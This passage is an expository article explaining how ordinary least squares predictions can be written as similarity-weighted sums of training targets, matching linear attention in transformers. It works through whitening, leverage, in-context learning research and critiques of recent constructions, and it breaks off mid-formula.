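# The linear-regression view of transformer attention: predictions as similarity-weighted sums of training targets

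## Least squares, attention and learning from a prompt

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is the standard way to fit a linear model. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on a set of training examples. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. An OLS prediction and the output of a simplified attention layer have the same algebraic form. Both are sums over a set of examples, each weighted by an inner product between that example and the new case. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) shows that the match is exact when attention is used without the softmax, the function that turns its raw scores into positive weights summing to one.

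The identity takes a few lines of algebra to derive. It is harder to settle whether language models "learn" from examples in a prompt by running a regression, as the identity might suggest.

### Ordinary least squares

Suppose a statistician wants to predict the rent of a flat from its floor area, age and distance from the city centre, and has data on N flats with known rents. The design matrix X holds the inputs in N rows, one per flat, and p columns, one per predictor. Row i is the input x_i, and the target y_i is that flat's rent. A column of ones in X gives the model an intercept. A linear model predicts y_i as x_i'β, where β is a list of p coefficients and the prime marks a transpose. This is the inner product of x_i and β, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

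OLS minimises the sum over all examples of (y_i − x_i'β)². At the minimum the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which yields p equations in p unknowns: X'Xβ = X'y. Write S = X'X for the Gram matrix. The solution is

β̂ = S⁻¹X'y,

and the prediction at a new input x* is

ŷ* = x*'β̂ = x*'S⁻¹X'y.

Each entry of S is the sum, over the examples, of the product of two predictors, and each entry of X'y is the same sum for one predictor and the target. Multiplying by S⁻¹ corrects for the predictors' scale and overlap. If floor area and number of rooms rise together across the flats, S⁻¹ keeps the information they share from being counted twice. The formula requires S to have an inverse, which it does whenever no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others.

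Most textbooks present the formula as two steps, computing the coefficients and then applying them to x*. Multiplying in a different order gives the same prediction, written as a weighted sum of the targets, where the similarity weight on y_i is ω_i = x*'S⁻¹x_i. Suppose there is a single predictor and no intercept, with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 3. Then S = 1 + 4 = 5 and X'y = 2 + 6 = 8, so the coefficient is 1.6 and the prediction at x* = 3 is 4.8. The similarity weights are 0.6 and 1.2, and the weighted sum 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 3 is also 4.8.

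### Attention, with and without the softmax

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes attention as a map from a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output. The query is a vector for the position that the layer is updating. Each position it can draw on has a key, which the layer compares with the query, and a value, which the layer includes in the weighted sum that forms the output. The layer computes the queries, keys and values by multiplying the token vectors by the learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V.

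With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, softmax attention is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK'/√d_k)V,

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. For one query q the output is Σ_i a_i v_i, with weights

a_i = exp(q'k_i/√d_k) / Σ_j exp(q'k_j/√d_k).

The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues divided the inner products by √d_k because they suspected that large ones push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean zero and variance one, their inner product has variance d_k before this scaling.

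Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the inner products themselves as weights:

output = Σ_i (q'k_i) v_i.

Without the softmax, the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the output is no longer an average and the layer can no longer put nearly all its weight on the best match. However, the sum can now be regrouped as (Σ_i v_i k_i')q. The matrix in parentheses has a fixed size and can be used for every query, so the computation needed to process a sequence grows linearly with its length instead of quadratically.

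Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues used that saving to build a faster transformer in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). Their version passes queries and keys through a function that keeps the weights positive, and still divides by the sum of the weights. In the literature on regression, "linear attention" usually means the simpler formula above, which is the only one of the two that matches OLS.

*An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020) explains attention through a much older estimator that predicts by averaging the targets of similar training cases. The new input is the query, the training inputs are the keys, and their targets are the values. In the toy data, the query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 2 and 3. Softmax attention gives weights of about 0.05 and 0.95 and an output of 2.95, and its output cannot exceed 3, the larger target,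 for any query. Linear attention gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 24, which is too large by a factor of exactly 5, the value of S. Dividing the keys by S gives an output of 4.8, the least-squares prediction.

With several predictors, a matrix replaces that division. A general similarity weight has the form ω_i = x*'Ωx_i, where the similarity matrix Ω determines how two inputs are compared. OLS sets Ω = S⁻¹. In an attention layer that applies W_Q to the new input and W_K to the training inputs, the product W_Q W_K' serves as Ω. OLS computes Ω afresh from each dataset, while a trained layer already has it, and much of what follows about transformers depends on this difference.

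### Two times of learning

A user can show a language model a few French words with their English translations, add one more French word, and get its translation back. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce in-context learning, in which the model uses examples in its prompt to answer a new case without any change to its parameters. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which typically put 10 to 100 worked examples into a prompt.

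Translation is a poor test bed, because the model may have met the word pairs before. Garg and colleagues therefore replaced words with numbers. Their prompt is a list of pairs followed by a new input,

(x_1, y_1), ..., (x_N, y_N), x*,

where y_i = f(x_i) and f is a function drawn at random for that prompt, for instance a linear function with random coefficients. A model in-context learns a class of functions, up to an error ε, if its average loss on such random prompts is at most ε. The definition concerns the quality of the answers and leaves open how the model arrives at them.

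As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, OLS fits this description: it takes a list of pairs and a new input, and returns a prediction. But mathematicians derived OLS from a stated objective, whereas a transformer learns how to use its prompt through optimisation over many prompts, without anyone specifying the procedure beforehand.

Learning happens at two times. During training, an optimiser adjusts W_Q, W_K, W_V and the model's other weights to reduce its errors over many prompts, each with its own function. Garg and colleagues ran 500,000 updates on batches of 64 prompts, so their model was trained on 32 million different linear functions. After training, the weights are fixed, and the N new pairs in a prompt change only the model's internal activations. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson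 and colleagues, 2022) describes this as learning on two time scales, and *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (Tan and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes slow memory in the weights from fast memory in the attention scores.

"Training data" means different things for OLS and for a transformer. For OLS, it means the N pairs in X and y. For a transformer, it means the earlier prompts used to learn its weights, while the N pairs are part of the current prompt. X and y stand for the N pairs in both cases.

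### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that attention "is" regression, or "does" regression, can mean any of the following:

1. Is the algebra identical, so that a least-squares prediction can take the form of a linear attention output?
2. Can a transformer with fixed weights carry out least squares on whatever prompt it receives?
3. Does a transformer that has gone through training actually do so?

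Algebraically, the answer is yes whenever S has an inverse, and the proof needs no facts about how transformers behave. Tan and Zhao prove a version of this for a one-layer linear transformer, showing that for any design matrix with no redundant columns and any targets, some setting of the parameters makes the output equal the OLS fit. The parameters may depend on the dataset, and in their construction the final output weights are computed from y, so the network reproduces a single regression that someone has already solved.

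Learning from a prompt instead requires a single setting of the parameters that works for every dataset. The algebra doesn't guarantee that one exists, because S⁻¹ changes from prompt to prompt while W_Q W_K' is fixed. Inverting a matrix also requires division, as Hagiwara (2026) notes in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, whereas attention supplies products and sums, so a transformer has to get the division from another component or approximate it by repeated steps. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that suitable weights exist for the building blocks of two regression algorithms. They add that such proofs bound the size of network that suffices to implement an algorithm, not to learn it.

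Whether training finds those weights has to be settled by experiments or by theorems about the training process. Matching predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, since two different procedures can give the same answers on the prompts a researcher tests. The section headings in von Oswald and colleagues' paper distinguish what linear attention *can* emulate from what trained transformers *do* mimic. In 2026, Hagiwara still called it unclear whether training produces the solvers that others have constructed by hand. That seems too sweeping for a single linear attention layer, where von Oswald and colleagues found trained weights that matched their construction, but it is a fair description of deep transformers with softmax.

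Some authors go from the mathematical link between OLS and attention to claims about how language models work. Tan and Zhao conclude that their result "strongly suggests" that the abilities of large language models are rooted in statistical operators such as OLS. In their supporting experiment, they used 500 points from the line y = 2x with a little noise, tied the query, key and value matrices to one shared number, fixed the output weight by formula, and trained only the shared number, which converged to the value that OLS requires. This shows that gradient descent can find the right number when everything else is set in advance. It is very little evidence about what a transformer would learn if other methods were possible. Goulet Coulombe is more careful and states explicitly that the identity is not a claim that language models perform OLS.

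### A short history

The algebra is much older than the transformer. In 1964 Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer pointed out that the perceptron, an early linear classifier, has a "dual" form, whose output is a sum of inner products between the new input and the training examples. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, restated that result in the language of keys and values for layers inside modern networks, and they say that none of the mathematics is new. Readings of transformer attention as a kernel method, meaning one that predicts through a similarity function between pairs of inputs, began with Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), who described softmax attention in *Transformer Dissection* as a kernel smoother, a similarity-weighted average. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) then worked out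 which class of kernels attention can learn. In 2022 Garg and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues studied transformers trained on regression prompts and compared their predictions with those of least squares and gradient descent. All of this work started from attention or from neural networks, whereas Goulet Coulombe (2025) started from the OLS formula and asked what attention operation it already contains. Tan and Zhao followed in 2026 with their one-layer construction. The mathematical novelty of these last two papers is modest. Goulet Coulombe grants that textbooks already print similar expressions for fitted values, and claims as new only their use in connecting OLS to attention.

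## A least-squares prediction as a weighted sum of training targets

### Deriving the weights

The OLS prediction at a new input x* is x*'S⁻¹X'y. To write it as a sum over the training examples, start with its last two factors. The columns of X' are the training inputs x_1, ..., x_N, so multiplying X' by y adds up those inputs, each scaled by its own target:

X'y = Σ_i x_i y_i.

Now substitute this sum into the prediction and move x*'S⁻¹ inside it:

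ŷ* = x*'S⁻¹(Σ_i x_i y_i) = Σ_i (x*'S⁻¹x_i) y_i = Σ_i ω_i y_i.

Each weight ω_i = x*'S⁻¹x_i is a single number because it is the product of a row of p entries, a p × p matrix and a column of p entries. The derivation uses only matrix multiplication and the existence of S⁻¹. It does not assume that the true relationship is linear, that the errors are random or that the examples are a fair sample. Goulet Coulombe stresses that the rearrangement is purely mechanical and holds for any dataset.

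For economic forecasters, the weights on training targets can be easier to interpret than regression coefficients. In *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) point out that a single coefficient means very little when there are 150 correlated predictors. But a macroeconomic dataset has few time periods, and analysts know many of them by name. If a forecast is written as a weighted sum of outcomes from periods such as 1974 and 2008, analysts can judge whether those periods are relevant. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concede that the same exercise is not useful for a large dataset of anonymous individuals.

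### Three points and a line

Suppose three training examples have inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets 1, 2 and 4, and a model with an intercept predicts the target at input 4. The rows of X are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), where the leading 1 is for the intercept, and x* is (1, 4). The Gram matrix S has rows (3, 6) and (6, 14), and its inverse has rows (7/3, −1) and (−1, 1/2). Multiplying x*' by S⁻¹ gives (−5/3, 1), so the weight on a training example is its input minus 5/3.

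| Training input | Target | Weight | Weight × target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/3 | 16/3 |
| Sum | | 1 | 16/3 |

The usual method, fitting the line and then evaluating it, gives the same answer. The line has slope 3/2 and intercept −2/3, so its value at 4 is 6 − 2/3 = 16/3, or about 5.33.

The weights were computed without the targets. If the third target were 7 instead of 4, the weights would stay the same and the prediction would rise by 3 × 4/3 = 4. An analyst can therefore compute each example's weight before anyone has measured an outcome. For this reason, Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2021), who study regression estimates of treatment effects in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, recommend inspecting the weights at the design stage of a study. However, if the analyst has already used the targets to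 choose the predictors in X, the weights depend indirectly on the targets.

Because the weights don't depend on the targets, "similarity" here can't reflect which predictors are relevant to the target. Suppose someone adds each flat's door number to the rent data. The weights will then reflect similarity in door number as well as in floor area, although door numbers have nothing to do with rent. The regression coefficient for door number can still come out near zero, since the coefficients are fitted to the targets.

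### Whitening

A weight x*'S⁻¹x_i looks like an inner product with a matrix in the way. A change of coordinates removes the matrix. Since S is symmetric and invertible, it has an eigendecomposition S = UΛU'. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues, each of which is the training inputs' sum of squares along one of those directions. Inverting S only inverts the eigenvalues, so S⁻¹ = UΛ⁻¹U'. Splitting Λ⁻¹ into two equal factors gives

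ω_i = (x*'UΛ^(−1/2))(Λ^(−1/2)U'x_i) = z*'z_i, where z = Λ^(−1/2)U'x.

The transformation from x to z rotates the inputs onto the new directions and then divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. Afterwards the Gram matrix of the training inputs is

Λ^(−1/2)U'SUΛ^(−1/2) = I,

so every coordinate has a sum of squares of one, and the products of any two coordinates sum to zero. The new input goes through the same transformation but has no influence on it.

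Statisticians call this whitening. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) defines it as a linear transformation that gives a random vector the identity matrix as its covariance. OLS uses S instead of the covariance matrix, and the two matrices differ only by a factor of N when the predictors have mean zero. If the data are not centred, the whitened coordinates are perpendicular but not necessarily uncorrelated.

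In the three-point example, weighting each target by the raw inner product x*'x_i gives the wrong prediction. The inner products are 5, 9 and 13, and the weighted sum is 75. Dividing by a constant would not help, because the correct weights are in the ratio −2 : 1 : 4.

Raw inner products depend on the units of measurement. If a statistician records floor area in square centimetres instead of square metres, that predictor grows by a factor of 10,000 and its contribution to every raw inner product grows by a factor of 100 million, which drowns out the age of the flat and its distance from the centre. The OLS weights do not change at all. More generally, replacing every input x by A'x, for any invertible matrix A, turns S into A'SA, and the weight becomes

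x*'A(A'SA)⁻¹A'x_i = x*'S⁻¹x_i.

Dividing each predictor by its standard deviation would deal with the units but, as Kessy and colleagues note, leave the correlations in place. Suppose floor area and number of rooms are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, so that S is N times the matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Two flats that are each one standard deviation above average on both predictors have a raw inner product of 2, one for area and one for rooms, even though the room count adds little information beyond the area. The OLS weight is 2/1.9, or about 1.05, divided by N, so the shared information counts roughly once.

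Two flats that are each one standard deviation above average in area and one below in rooms also have a raw inner product of 2, but the OLS weight is (2/0.1)/N = 20/N. Flats with a few very large rooms are rare in these data and provide most of the information about how rent varies when area and room count diverge, so OLS gives large weights to the few examples it has.

The eigendecomposition is only one way to split S⁻¹. For any matrix M with MM' = S⁻¹,

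ω_i = x*'MM'x_i = (M'x*)'(M'x_i),

so the weights are again plain inner products, now between inputs transformed by M'. Kessy and colleagues show that there are infinitely many whitening matrices, which differ from one another only by a rotation or reflection. They compare five common choices, including one built from eigenvectors, one that uses the symmetric square root of the inverse covariance matrix, and one that uses a triangular factor. The choice matters to someone who wants to interpret the individual coordinates. It makes no difference to OLS, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their inner products alone.

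For the three points, a triangular factor gives the simplest coordinates, mapping an input x to (1/√3, (x − 2)/√2). The training inputs become (0.58, −0.71), (0.58, 0) and (0.58, 0.71), and the new input becomes (0.58, 1.41). The inner product of the new input with the third training input is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, as before.

### Length, angle and sign

An inner product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so

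ω_i = ‖z*‖ ‖z_i‖ cos θ_i.

All the weights share the factor ‖z*‖, so it does not affect their relative sizes. These depend on each training example's length ‖z_i‖, which is its distance from the origin of the whitened space, and its angle to the new input. In the three-point example, the inputs 1 and 3 have the same whitened length, about 0.91, but receive weights of −2/3 and 4/3 because their angles to the new input are about 119 and 17 degrees.

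This kind of similarity is different from closeness. With the same three training inputs, a prediction at 2 gives each a weight of 1/3, even though one of them is also 2. At 2.5 the weights are 1/12, 1/3 and 7/12, so the inputs 2 and 3 get very different weights although they are equally far from 2.5. Shalizi (2019), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, calls this a peculiar way to smooth data, because an example's weight depends on its distance from the centre of the data, not from the point of prediction.

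Goulet Coulombe's remark that observations closer to the target receive greater weight therefore needs a qualification. Expanding the squared distance between two whitened inputs gives

ω_i = ½(‖z*‖² + ‖z_i‖² − ‖z* − z_i‖²).

Among examples of equal whitened length, the closest does get the largest weight. Otherwise a remote example can outweigh a near one.

K-nearest neighbours predicts by averaging the targets of the k training inputs closest to the new one, so each of those targets has weight 1/k and the rest have weight zero. Shalizi calls both this method and OLS linear smoothers, meaning methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the targets, with weights computed from the inputs. But they extrapolate differently. With k = 2, nearest neighbours predicts 3 at the input 4 and would still predict 3 at 400, whereas OLS continues along its line to about 599. With plenty of data nearby,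 nearest neighbours can follow a curve that a straight line would miss.

OLS weights can also be negative, which has no counterpart in nearest neighbours. A weight is negative when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. In the three-point example, raising the first target lifts the left end of the fitted line and lowers the right end, so the prediction at 4 falls. A high target on the far side of the data is evidence for a flatter slope, and so for a lower value at the test point.

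Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare negative weights to short positions, in which an investor profits when an asset falls. They examined several models' forecasts of US inflation for the third quarter of 2020. Inflation turned out to be 4.5%, but all the forecasts were too low, some as low as −5%. Part of the error arose because some models gave negative weights to the inflation spike of the late 1970s, treating early 2020 as its opposite. The high inflation of the 1970s therefore pushed their 2020 forecasts further into deflation. These models were more elaborate than OLS, but their forecasts were also weighted sums of training targets, and the mistake was visible in the signs of the weights.

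Negative weights are more awkward in survey statistics, where a weight usually indicates how many people a respondent represents. A weight of one half halves someone's share of the population and a weight of zero removes them, but *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) raises the question of what a weight of −1 could mean for a person. Yet in data on a job-training programme with 185 participants and 2,490 non-participants, Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta found that a standard regression gave a large negative weight to a non-participant who had earned more than $150,000 in 1975.

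### When the weights sum to one

The weights in the table sum to one. This happens whenever the model has an intercept, and it follows from a more general property. Multiply each training input by its weight and add up the results:

Σ_i ω_i x_i' = x*'S⁻¹ Σ_i x_i x_i' = x*'S⁻¹S = x*'.

The weights that produce the prediction also reproduce the new input exactly, so Σ_i ω_i x_i = x*. With an intercept, the first entry of every x_i and of x* is 1, and comparing first entries proves that Σ_i ω_i = 1. In the three-point example, the predictor entry gives −2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 + 4/3 × 3 = 4, which is the new input.

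Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta give an equivalent formula that makes the role of the intercept easier to see. Leave the constant out of the inputs, write x̄ for the mean training input and S_c for the Gram matrix of the deviations from that mean. Then

ω_i = 1/N + (x_i − x̄)'S_c⁻¹(x* − x̄).

Each example's weight is 1/N plus an adjustment that depends on where the example lies relative to the mean. The adjustments sum to zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

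Without an intercept, the weights can sum to any value. In the earlier two-point example they sum to 1.8, so adding 10 to both targets would add 18 to the prediction, instead of the 10 it would add if the weights summed to one.

Authors, including Shalizi and Goulet Coulombe, often describe the OLS prediction as a weighted average of the targets. The phrase is imprecise even when the weights sum to one, because some can be negative and others greater than one. The prediction of 5.33 in the example is higher than any of the three targets.

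Some of this is unavoidable. Non-negative weights that sum to one can only reproduce an input that lies among the training inputs, and no such weights turn 1, 2 and 3 into 4. Any method that reproduces an outlying input exactly must therefore use a negative weight somewhere, which softmax attention cannot do. OLS does so as sparingly as possible, in the sense that its weights have the smallest sum of squares of any that reproduce x*. To see why, let d_i be the difference between some other set of suitable weights and the OLS weights. Both sets reproduce x*, so Σ_i d_i x_i = 0, and hence

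Σ_i ω_i d_i = x*'S⁻¹ Σ_i x_i d_i = 0.

The other set's sum of squares is then Σ_i ω_i² + Σ_i d_i², which is larger unless every d_i is zero.

Small squared weights reduce the effect of noisy targets on the prediction. If the noise is uncorrelated across targets and has the same variance in each, the noise in the prediction has that variance multiplied by Σ_i ω_i². This sum equals ‖z*‖², the squared whitened length of the new input. In the three-point example, it is 1/3 for a prediction at 2 and 7/3 for a prediction at 4, so the noise variance is seven times as large for the prediction outside the data.

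Unlike the identity, that calculation needs an assumption about the noise, and so does any judgement about whether the prediction is good. The targets 1, 2 and 4 could come from a noisy straight line, in which case 5.33 is a sensible guess at the next value. They could also come from a quantity that doubles at every step, in which case the next value is 8. The weights are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 in both cases. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta similarly note that extrapolating through negative weights does no harm if the model is correct but can produce severe bias if it is wrong.

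### The hat matrix and leverage

Statisticians have long studied these weights for the special case in which the "new" input is one of the training inputs. Stacking the weights for all N of them gives the matrix

H = XS⁻¹X', with entries h_ij = x_i'S⁻¹x_j,

and the fitted values are ŷ = Hy. John Tukey named it the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y, and Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) set out its uses in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*. For the three points it is

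| Fitted value at | Weight on target 1 | Weight on target 2 | Weight on target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Input 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Input 3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

The diagonal entry h_ii is the leverage of example i, the weight that its target has in its own fitted value. It equals ‖z_i‖², the square of the whitened length that appeared above as a factor in the similarity weight. An example with high leverage therefore tends to receive large weights, positive or negative, in predictions for other inputs too.

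Leverage always lies between 0 and 1. The reason is that H leaves a set of fitted values unchanged when applied to them a second time, so HH = H. Since H is also symmetric, this implies

h_ii = Σ_j h_ij² = h_ii² + Σ_{j≠i} h_ij²,

and a number that is at least as large as its own square must lie in that range. A weight in a prediction at a new input has no such ceiling, as the 4/3 in the example shows. The leverages sum to p, the number of columns in X, which is 2 here (5/6 + 1/3 + 5/6). The average leverage is therefore p/N, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying attention to any example with more than twice that.

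Their own example uses ten wooden beams, with strength as the target and specific gravity and moisture content as predictors. Denser beams in the sample tend to be drier. Beam 4 is light and dry, which is an unusual combination even though neither measurement is extreme on its own. Whitening singles it out for the same reason that it singled out the flats with a few very large rooms. Its leverage is 0.604, the highest of the ten and just over the threshold of 0.6. Beams 1 and 4 lie on opposite sides of the band formed by the other beams, and the weight between them is −0.274, so a stronger beam 4 would lower the fitted strength of beam 1.

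How much an example distorts the fit depends on its target as well as its leverage. Beam 4's strength was roughly what a fit to the other nine beams would predict. Beam 1 had a lower leverage, 0.418, but was much weaker than a fit to the others would predict, and Hoaglin and Welsch found that leaving it out moved the fitted values more than leaving out beam 4 did.

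## The same formula written as queries, keys and values

### Assigning the roles

The similarity weights of a least-squares prediction are already inner products, so turning them into attention scores is mostly a matter of naming. Goulet Coulombe collects the new inputs as the rows of a matrix X_* and sets

Q = X_*W_Q, K = XW_K, V = y.

As before, the new inputs supply the queries, the training inputs the keys and the targets the values. With the identity function in place of the softmax, the output is

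QK'V = X_*W_QW_K'X'y,

which equals the OLS predictions X_*S⁻¹X'y when W_QW_K' = S⁻¹. The usual division by √d_k makes no difference, since W_Q can absorb it.

Only the product W_QW_K' matters, so we can either whiten both sides, with W_Q = W_K = UΛ^(−1/2), or use the training inputs unchanged as keys and put all of S⁻¹ into the query. In the three-point example (inputs 1, 2 and 3, targets 1, 2 and 4, and a prediction at 4), the second choice turns the new input (1, 4) into the query (−5/3, 1). The keys are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), and their inner products with the query are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, the same weights as before.

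Attention values are usually vectors, and V can have several columns in regression too. If the data on flats also include sale prices and heating bills, the same weights give all three predictions, because the weights do not depend on the targets.

Since S⁻¹ is symmetric, OLS similarity is the same in both directions. A transformer learns W_Q and W_K separately, so one token can give another a high score without the reverse being true. Goulet Coulombe cites mixed evidence on how much this asymmetry helps. Tsai and colleagues found no material difference between symmetric and asymmetric versions in translation and language modelling, while Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) found that language models that predict each token from the earlier ones performed modestly worse when they used one matrix for both queries and keys.

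This is cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of vectors and the keys from another. A model translating English into French uses cross-attention to draw on the English sentence while producing the French one. In self-attention, every vector in a single sequence supplies a query, a key and a value. Replacing X_* with X in the formula gives the fitted values Hy. Goulet Coulombe describes this case as closer to self-attention because the queries and keys now both come from X. The values still come from the targets.

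*Attentive Neural Processes* (Kim, Mnih and colleagues, 2019) had already used cross-attention in much the same way in a trained regression model. Its queries come from the inputs that need predictions and its keys from the inputs with known outputs. However, each value is a learned encoding of the whole pair (x_i, y_i), the weights pass through a softmax, and a further network turns the result into a prediction. The model was trained on a fresh batch of random curves at every step, with between 3 and 100 known points, so a single set of parameters had to work for all the curves, a requirement the OLS mapping does not meet.

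We can also assign the roles differently for the same prediction. Irie and colleagues write a linear layer trained by gradient descent as attention over its training inputs, using error signals as the values and no similarity matrix. In the two-point example, the inputs are 1 and 2, the targets are 2 and 3, and there is no intercept. Starting from a coefficient of zero, one gradient step of size 0.2 on half the sum of squared errors gives 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 1.6, the OLS coefficient. Written as attention, the values are the errors times the step size, 0.4 and 0.6. Their keys' raw inner products with the query 3 are 3 and 6, so the output is 1.2 + 3.6 = 4.8, as before. Knowing that a prediction can be written as attention is therefore not enough to tell how it was computed.

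### Fitting the similarity matrix

Goulet Coulombe also asks whether S⁻¹ would emerge from an optimisation problem in which the similarity matrix itself is the unknown:

minimise ‖y − XΩX'y‖² over all p × p matrices Ω.

The task is to choose how to compare inputs so that the similarity-weighted sums of the targets fit the targets as closely as possible. The 2025 version of the paper states that the first-order conditions lead "inevitably" to Ω = S⁻¹, but an appendix in the 2026 revision shows that S⁻¹ is only one of many solutions when there is a single target vector.

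To see why, let c = X'y, a list of p numbers. The objective depends on Ω only through Ωc, which takes the place of the coefficients β in ordinary least squares. The objective therefore reaches its minimum exactly when Ωc = β̂ = S⁻¹c. This gives p equations for the p² entries of Ω. Any matrix S⁻¹ + Δ with Δc = 0 satisfies them, and when c is nonzero these matrices form a family with p(p − 1) free dimensions.

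Some members of the family are unrelated to similarity. For the three points, c = (7, 17) and β̂ = (−2/3, 3/2), so the matrix with rows (−2/21, 0) and (3/14, 0) satisfies Ωc = β̂. This matrix has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single column.

| Training input | Target | Weight with Ω = S⁻¹ | Weight with the rank-one Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2/3 | 16/21 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 16/21 |
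| 3 | 4 | 4/3 | 16/21 |
| Prediction at 4 | | 16/3 | 16/3 |
| Prediction at 4 if the third target is 7 | | 28/3 | 160/21 |

The rank-one matrix stores the already computed regression coefficients divided by the sum of the targets, which is 7. Attention then adds up the targets and multiplies by their sum, which cancels the division, without comparing any inputs. With the original targets, the result matches OLS at every new input, but when the third target changes to 7, the prediction is about 7.6 instead of the correct 9.3.

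Requiring W_Q = W_K does not remove the ambiguity. The matrix β̂β̂'/(β̂'c) is symmetric, has rank one and also solves the problem. Its weights are

ω_i = ŷ*ŷ_i / Σ_j ŷ_j²,

so in the rent data a flat would get more weight the higher its own predicted rent. An irrelevant predictor such as the door number would hardly affect these weights, but only because the targets have already been used to estimate β̂.

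S⁻¹ is the only solution if the same Ω must be optimal for every target vector y. Ωc = S⁻¹c must then hold for every c = X'y. When X has full column rank, so that no predictor is redundant, c can be any vector of p numbers, and two matrices that agree on every vector are equal. Only p target vectors are needed if the resulting vectors c are linearly independent. For the three points, the targets (1, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 7) are together enough to imply Ω = S⁻¹.

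A single regression therefore does not determine how its inputs should be compared. The inverse Gram matrix gives the comparison to use when the same one must work for many regressions on the same inputs. Training a transformer on prompts is more demanding, because the inputs change as well. The prompt also does not contain the answer to its question, whereas in the problem above y_i is among the values used to fit y_i.

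Solving the problem is a poor way to run a regression. Goulet Coulombe notes that even a symmetric Ω has p(p + 1)/2 free parameters, so with 150 predictors there are 11,325 unknowns instead of 150.

### Moving the targets into the output weights

Tan and Zhao use self-attention, so the queries, keys and values in their layer all come from X. The targets have to enter somewhere else. Leaving out a feed-forward matrix that they set to the identity, their layer computes

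(1/N)(XW_Q)(XW_K)'(XW_V)P,

where P is a list of output weights. They take a whitening matrix L with LL' = NS⁻¹ and set

W_Q = W_K = W_V = L and P = L'X'y/N.

Whitening implies that (XL)'(XL)/N = I, so the attention part reduces to XL and the output is XLP = XS⁻¹X'y, the OLS fitted values.

Tan and Zhao derive this layer from XLP by inserting the identity matrix (XL)'(XL)/N between XL and P. The attention step therefore returns the whitened inputs unchanged, and a plain linear layer would give the same output. For the three points, one choice of L turns an input x into (1, 1.22(x − 2)), and P is then (2.33, 1.22), whose entries are the mean target and a rescaled slope.

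To test whether training would find this configuration, Tan and Zhao ran the 500-point experiment described earlier, with L as the only trainable number and P still given by its formula. They started L at 0.5 and trained it for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The predictions matched OLS within the first 1,000 epochs, and they conclude that gradient descent drives the model to carry out OLS "spontaneously".

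There was hardly any other possible outcome. Let s be the mean square of the inputs and b the OLS coefficient. Substituting the formula for P into the layer gives an output of

L⁴s²bx

at input x. Before training begins, the model is already a line through the origin whose slope is a multiple of the OLS slope, and training only has to bring the factor L⁴s² to one. OLS minimises the squared error by definition, so any optimiser that succeeds in minimising that error from a positive starting value must arrive at L = 1/√s. With a single predictor, the experiment does not even test whether training can find the matrix that corrects for correlations, and with a single dataset it cannot test learning from a prompt.

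### New data, old parameters

Both constructions compute the layer's parameters from the very dataset that the layer then processes, which a transformer with fixed weights cannot do.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, illustrates the difficulty with a prompt that contains two noiseless examples of a single predictor. The least-squares coefficient is

(x_1y_1 + x_2y_2) / (x_1² + x_2²).

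The transformer has to represent this computation in its activations. Linear attention can compute the sum of products in the numerator, but the denominator is different for every prompt.

One linear attention layer with a fixed Ω cannot match OLS on all datasets, as rescaling the inputs shows. Doubling every input, including the new one, while keeping the targets fixed makes each weight x*'Ωx_i four times as large, and so the output too. The OLS prediction does not change, so unless it is zero, the layer cannot match it on both the original and the doubled data.

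Tan and Zhao derive a formula for the error that results from keeping L fixed. Let Σ_x be the original Gram matrix divided by the number of examples, and Σ_z the corresponding matrix for a new dataset with inputs Z and targets Zβ. The layer predicts

ZΣ_x⁻¹Σ_zβ

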